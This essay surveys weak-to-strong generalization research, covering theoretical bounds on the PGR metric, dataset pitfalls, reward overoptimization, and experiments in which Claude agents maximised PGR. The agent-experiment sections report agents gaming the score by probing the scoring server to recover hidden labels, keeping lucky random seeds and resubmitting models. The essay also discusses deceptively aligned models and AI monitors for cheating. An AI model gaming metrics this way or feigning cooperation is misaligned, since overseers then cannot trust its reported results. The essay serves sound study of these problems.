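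On yes-or-no questions, a student's gain in accuracy over its supervisor is the share of questions on which it corrects the supervisor, minus the share on which it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Disagreement between the two models is the sum of those shares. If they disagree on 20% of questions, the student could be anywhere from 20 percentage points better to 20 points worse.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the result to classification with cross-entropy loss. Their main theorem still needs a convex set of strong models. Without one, they analyse weighted averages of several strong models and add an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derived bounds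 for classification that don't require convexity:

weak error − C√D ≤ student error ≤ weak error + C√D

Here D measures the difference between the two models' predicted probabilities, and C is a constant. When the models disagree more, the student can improve more, but it can also get worse by a larger amount. The lower bound also suggests a conflict in naive finetuning, because training the student to make D small limits how much it can improve.

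Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, compared the models' internal representations. They measured the overlap between what the weak model's main features miss and what the strong model's main features cover. The strong model can learn the weak model's errors that fall in this overlap, so it should perform better when the overlap is smaller. The measure needs no labels for the task, and it correlated strongly with the strong model's performance in tests on 150 small transformers and 52 language models.

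This is more useful than disagreement for choosing between pairs of models because it takes both models' representations into account. But it predicts trends across pairs, not the error of any particular student. The theory also describes how far the student falls short of the ceiling, which is close to the student's true error only if the ceiling is nearly perfect. On a task nobody can check, we would have to assume that it is.

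### Whether average accuracy tracks safety

PGR can be high even when a student misses every dangerous case. Suppose a test has 10,000 computer scripts, of which 100 are malicious. The supervisor catches 80 of them but wrongly flags 480 safe scripts, so its accuracy is 95%. The student calls every script safe, which misses all 100 malicious ones but still scores 99%. If the ceiling is 100%, the student's PGR is 0.8.

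OpenAI's language tasks had equal numbers of yes and no answers, which prevents this failure. A real monitoring system would see mostly safe behaviour, and its developers couldn't balance the data without knowing which cases were unsafe. Burns and colleagues reported that some confidence losses worked poorly when the training data was highly unbalanced.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues at Anthropic and the training programme MATS tested whether standard datasets make elicitation methods look better than they are. They studied methods that use no labels and methods that learn from labels on an easier task. Standard datasets tend to have balanced classes, questions with definite answers and no feature more prominent to the model than truth. The researchers built datasets without these advantages,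 and no method performed reliably well on any of the three resulting challenges.

Most methods sorted political statements by political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy. On a mixture of math solutions and political opinions, many were as confident about the opinions as about the math, and one marked every liberal opinion correct. Methods that used no labels also did poorly at spotting malicious sequences of computer commands, even when half the training examples were malicious, partly because they picked up on features such as length. They often did worse when malicious examples were rare or absent.

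The study didn't test weak-to-strong finetuning, so it isn't direct evidence that high PGR scores are inflated. It is still relevant because OpenAI's language tasks share at least one of the features that made methods look better than they were, balanced classes, and because the confidence loss resembles some of the methods that failed. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), an accompanying post, warns that such failures could go unnoticed. If developers used one of these methods to detect AI lawbreaking that people can't see, they would have no correct answers to check it against.

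*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) provides direct evidence on systematic errors. One example is telling cows from camels in photographs. Most of the cows stand in pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so a model can come to rely on the background. The atypical photographs form a minority group. η_ℓ is that group's share of the supervisor's training data, and η_u is its share of the data the supervisor labels for the student.

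In the regression model, the student always beats its supervisor if the two shares are equal and there are enough weak labels. If the shares differ, the student can fail to beat it even with unlimited weak labels, and its gain tends to shrink as the squared difference between them, (η_u − η_ℓ)², grows. Experiments on image benchmarks supported the theory, and retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about improved the results. Human supervisors of a superhuman model could face this kind of mismatch, because they would learn from cases they understand and then label cases they don't.

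An average score can hide poor results on the cases of most interest. For superalignment, those are the hardest cases, which people can't check. In OpenAI's chess experiments, Burns and colleagues finetuned models on correct answers to easy puzzles only. The models improved on the full test set, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than without finetuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

### Whether the methods will survive optimisation and stronger models

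A reward model has to do more than perform well on a test set, because developers train another model to get high scores from it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how the reward model's score usually keeps rising during this training, while the quality that people would perceive improves for a time and then often falls. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a review, calls this overoptimization the best-known challenge for learned reward models.

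Test accuracy gives little warning that training will exploit a reward model's rare errors. Suppose a reward model wildly overrates one answer in 1,000. A test on 1,000 random answers would contain about one of these, which would hardly affect accuracy or PGR. But if a chatbot produces 10,000 answers and training favours those with the highest scores, about ten will be overrated, and training will probably favour them. Researchers who select methods by PGR, as Anthropic's AI agents did in 2026, similarly risk choosing methods whose PGR is misleadingly high.

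Burns and colleagues left open whether a reward model with a high PGR would stay reliable when another model is optimised against it. Their plan assumes either that researchers can make the elicited model robust enough for this, or that alignment will need only a little optimisation. As a fallback, people could question the elicited model by hand without training anything on its scores.

Researchers could help answer the question by adapting an experiment by Gao and colleagues, described in the 2023 paper on ensembles. In that experiment, a large "gold" reward model stood in for human judges and supplied the preferences for training smaller reward models. Researchers could instead train a strong reward model on a weak supervisor's labels, optimize a chatbot against it, and have the gold model grade the chatbot as training continues. In the original experiment, larger reward models and more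 data reduced overoptimization. That is mildly encouraging for strong students, but those reward models learned from the gold model's own preferences, without a weak supervisor's systematic mistakes.

Burns and colleagues wanted to align the first models capable of automating alignment research, which they assumed would be only moderately superhuman, and then use those models to help align stronger ones. They gave four orders of magnitude of effective compute as an example of the gap people might need to bridge, compared with seven in their experiments. This partly answers the forum post's objection about stronger students, since the methods wouldn't have to work across an unlimited gap.

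It also makes assumptions that PGR doesn't test. One is that moderately superhuman models will have enough time to do the research before much stronger ones arrive. Another is that pretrained models won't be deceptively aligned, which would mean feigning cooperation during training while having goals of their own. A model that gave honest answers only where people could check them would still get a high PGR.

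The methods' uneven record is another reason for doubt, especially since they did worst on reward modelling, the task closest to how developers align chatbots. One of the OpenAI researchers, contacted by the forum poster, reported no longer working on the approach because it sometimes fails.

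## What happened when AI agents were set to maximise PGR

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine AI agents to maximise PGR. The agents, all copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reached a PGR of 0.97 on a task where two of the researchers had reached 0.23.

### The experiment

The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, both small enough that a finetuning run took under two hours. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, much like OpenAI's reward-modelling task. Some test questions came from the same datasets as the training data, and others from two different datasets, to check whether a method still worked out of distribution (on data unlike its training data).

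Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four known methods: training on all the weak labels, training only on the confident ones, eliciting labels from the strong model without a supervisor, and training the strong model to write critiques that help the supervisor judge. Their best result was a PGR of 0.23.

Each agent then worked in its own isolated computing environment, with the researchers' code for these methods. It could post findings to a shared forum, exchange code with the others, and send predictions to a server that returned their PGR. The true labels stayed on the server. The agents worked for 800 hours in total over five days and cost about $18,000.

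The comparison between people and AI is uneven. The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents also worked for 800 hours in total, more than two people could in a week. The experiment shows that agents can search widely and cheaply, but not that their ideas are better than a researcher's.

Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague direction, such as reweighting the data. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the experiment, agents without these starting points soon converged on a few ideas but still reached almost triple the human baseline. Prescribing a fixed workflow also hurt results, because it pushed agents into full training runs before they had tested their ideas in smaller experiments.

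PGR suited this kind of search because a server could score every idea automatically. Anthropic chose the problem for that reason and acknowledged that most alignment problems are less neat. It hoped better weak-to-strong methods could eventually help train agents for work that is hard to score, such as planning research projects.

### A method that corrects weak labels

One of the agents' methods, EM Posterior, estimates which weak labels are wrong and trains the student on corrected ones. It reached a PGR of 0.78. Wen and colleagues describe roughly these steps:

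1. The strong model, before any finetuning, compares the two answers in each pair. It does this with several prompts and with the answers in both orders, and the method records how strongly it favours one answer each time.
2. The method estimates how often the supervisor errs on different kinds of example. It considers the supervisor's confidence, the strong model's average preference, how much that preference varies, and whether the two models agree. It needs no true labels, because it looks for the error rates that make the observed weak labels most probable.
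3. Bayes' rule combines the strong model's preference with the weak label to give a new probability that each answer is the better one.
4. The student trains on these probabilities. The method then uses the student's predictions to re-estimate the supervisor's errors and correct the labels again, for two rounds.

Suppose the strong model gives answer A a 30% chance of being better, but the weak label is A. If the supervisor picks A 70% of the time when A is better and 40% of the time when it isn't, the corrected probability of A is:

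(0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.43

The student therefore trains slightly towards B, against the weak label. With a more reliable supervisor, at 90% and 10%, the same calculation gives 0.79, so the student trains towards the weak label.

Like OpenAI's confidence loss, this method relies on the strong model's own predictions. When the supervisor seems unreliable, the corrected label is close to what the strong model initially predicted, so the method needs those initial predictions to be informative.

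The agents found several other methods that beat the human baseline:

| Method | Main idea | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| CCS + Evolution Strategy | Find a direction in the strong model's activations that seems to track the better answer, favour weak labels that agree with it, and average 16 trained models | 0.93 |
| EM Posterior | Estimate the supervisor's errors and correct its labels | 0.78 |
| Overlap Density | Train on the half of the data where the weak labels best fit the strong model's internal representations | 0.75 |
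| MDL Curriculum | Train on the supervisor's most confident labels first, then on all of them at a lower learning rate | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Soften the labels of examples from which the model learns little | 0.62 |

The curriculum changes ordinary finetuning only slightly, and the researchers had already tried training on confident labels. It still scored nearly three times their best result, which suggests that their baseline was not hard to beat or that some of the agents' gains came from selecting high scores.

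### What a score of 0.97 means

Researchers normally use a validation set to choose between methods, then score the best one once on a separate test set. But the agents could submit as often as they liked and saw the PGR of each submission. As Wen and colleagues acknowledge, this in effect made the test set a validation set.

Repeated scoring inflates the best result even if nobody cheats. Suppose 100 submissions are equally good, and chance alone gives their PGRs a standard deviation of 0.05. On average, the highest score will be about 0.125 above the true value. Luck of that size could raise a PGR from 0.85 to 0.97, but not from 0.23.

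Some agents deliberately exploited chance by training models with many random seeds, keeping the one with the best score and using it to train the next generation. Agents also recovered true labels from the server's feedback by changing a single prediction and checking whether PGR rose. They did this for the five examples they were least sure about.

Other tricks relied on the data. On a math task, where the student judged whether solutions were correct, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and told the student to choose it. On a coding task, agents grouped solutions by the AI model that had written them and worked out which groups were more often correct. They also wrote tests, ran the code and used the results as labels.

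PGR can't reveal any of this, because it doesn't depend on how the student got its answers. A student that learned the answers from running code could score 1 even if its supervisor had guessed at random.

The out-of-distribution tests also missed some of the shortcuts. The new math problems came from a different source and the new coding problems were harder, but methods that exploited patterns in the data still scored well. For example, a method that picks the most common answer can still score well on new questions if that answer is usually correct.

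Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each attempt to block them. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was around ten per several hundred hours of research. At looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks. The researchers ran the main search on chat preferences because that dataset was harder to game, and Anthropic disqualified the entries in which it found cheating.

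Such entries are hard to find in an agent's logs. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI monitors on 169 logs that contained cheating, drawn from 13 research tasks including a version of this one. The median log had 264 commands, of which only one was a cheat. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, scored about 65 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed cheats and false alarms. The researchers had inserted the cheats in 128 of the logs, partly because agents rarely cheated when their instructions explicitly forbade it.

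### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

Wen and colleagues next tried two of the agents' best methods on the math and coding datasets. They could adjust training settings but not the methods. The top method reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding. Anthropic reported that the coding score was still double the human baseline. The second method reached 0.75 on math but made performance worse on coding. This method depended on the strong model's zero-shot predictions, which were much weaker for code.

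The math result is good evidence that the top method didn't work only because of quirks in the chat data, but it doesn't show that the method would work with other models. In the one trial on a production model, the researchers used EM Posterior to train Claude Sonnet 4 on chat preferences, and the model's score on held-out data rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic described EM Posterior as the agents' most effective method, but it had scored 0.78, so the trial doesn't show how the method that scored 0.97 would have done.

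Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit what the model knew. They had asked it to choose A or B in a single token, and its preferences were too weak to correct the labels. Letting it reason before choosing might have produced a clearer signal, but they didn't test this. They also noted that the agents' methods tend to exploit features of particular models and datasets. They advise using several domains during the search and then testing the methods on entirely new datasets.

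### Measuring the distance to a perfect score

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents a similar ratio to maximise. Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to reduce ten alignment failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the score on each was:

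headroom closed = (trained model's score − untrained model's score) ÷ (1 − untrained model's score)

The agents maximised the geometric mean of PGR across the benchmarks, where 1 is a perfect score. This mean is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so closing 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores 0 rather than the 0.4 an ordinary average would give.

The two ratios can differ widely for the same improvement. Suppose training raises a model from 60% to 78%, and training on true labels would have raised it to 80%. The model has closed 90% of the gap to the trained ceiling but only 45% of the gap to a perfect score. Using a perfect score as the ceiling prevents ratios above 1. Chen and colleagues also avoided very small gaps by excluding benchmarks where the model already scored 0.9 or more. But a perfect score may be unattainable if a benchmark contains ambiguous questions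 or wrong answers.

This experiment had no weak supervisor. The score's floor is the target model's behaviour before training, so good behaviour the model already had doesn't count towards it. The score measures safety behaviour more directly than PGR does, but only for failures that someone already knows how to test for. It also doesn't show whether people could supervise a model on tasks they can't judge.

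A model could get a perfect jailbreak score by refusing every request, so Chen and colleagues rejected methods that significantly reduced general capability. The check was fairly loose. All ten winning methods lowered instruction-following scores, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, but on a test of 200 prompts none of these drops was large enough to fail the check.

The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. Anthropic reported that they averaged 85% on deception, while proposals from six experienced researchers averaged 20%. Chen and colleagues didn't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results, while the agents' reported score was the best of about 150 attempts.

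The researchers guarded against some of the problems in the April experiment. The agents never saw the benchmarks' test examples, and one benchmark for each failure was hidden from them entirely. The top method improved on the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. A monitor still flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, mostly because agents resubmitted the same model, hoping for a higher score by chance. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and none was the reported winner.

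A trial on a production-scale model also went better than the one with Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours. The released Opus 4.8 had closed 72%. But the agent had optimised against the same automated audit that produced its final score, so 65% probably overstates the improvement.

### How much of alignment research can become a number

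Jan Leike, who worked on both the OpenAI and Anthropic PGR experiments, thinks agents can already make progress on many alignment problems in this way. In *Alignment is not solved*, he lists PGR as the measure for weak-to-strong generalization and two related fields, and automated audits as the measure for production models. For other problems, researchers could write a scoring guide, let agents optimise against it, and revise it until it is hard to exploit. He accepts that some tasks still lack reliable measures, but expects agents to make up for weak judgement partly by trying many ideas and replicating the most interesting results.

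frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, a forum post, also wants more safety tasks with a numerical score, so that researchers have more time to choose metrics and interpret surprising results. The post concedes that some questions are hard to score, including whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, argue that errors in this remaining judgement could be catastrophic. They distinguish crisp tasks, where success is easy to verify, from fuzzy ones, where it isn't. Raising PGR is a crisp task, but deciding what the result implies about a superhuman model is fuzzy. Later experiments expose such errors in many sciences, but in alignment people might discover a mistake only after deploying a dangerous model.

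Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to design their own metrics eventually, and a hidden flaw in such a metric would affect all the research that used it as a target. Agents built on the same model may share blind spots, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent researchers.

Chen and colleagues respond that in their experiment an objective benchmark, not a fallible person, decides whether a fix works. This helps with scoring, but people still have to decide what to score. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that new or rare failures may have no benchmark.

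So far, AI is not very good at making those decisions. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two safety research proposals, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had clear preferences. The best model agreed with those preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher and 50% for guessing.

Li and colleagues also asked an agent to create benchmarks for other research agents. When the agent chose its own topic, it made a benchmark so easy that Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100. When people asked for a benchmark about replies to peer reviewers, Opus 5 scored 83 on the one made from a single sentence of direction and 66 on the one made from a detailed plan and source material. Each score comes from a single benchmark of ten tasks. Li and colleagues expect agents to need less help as models improve.
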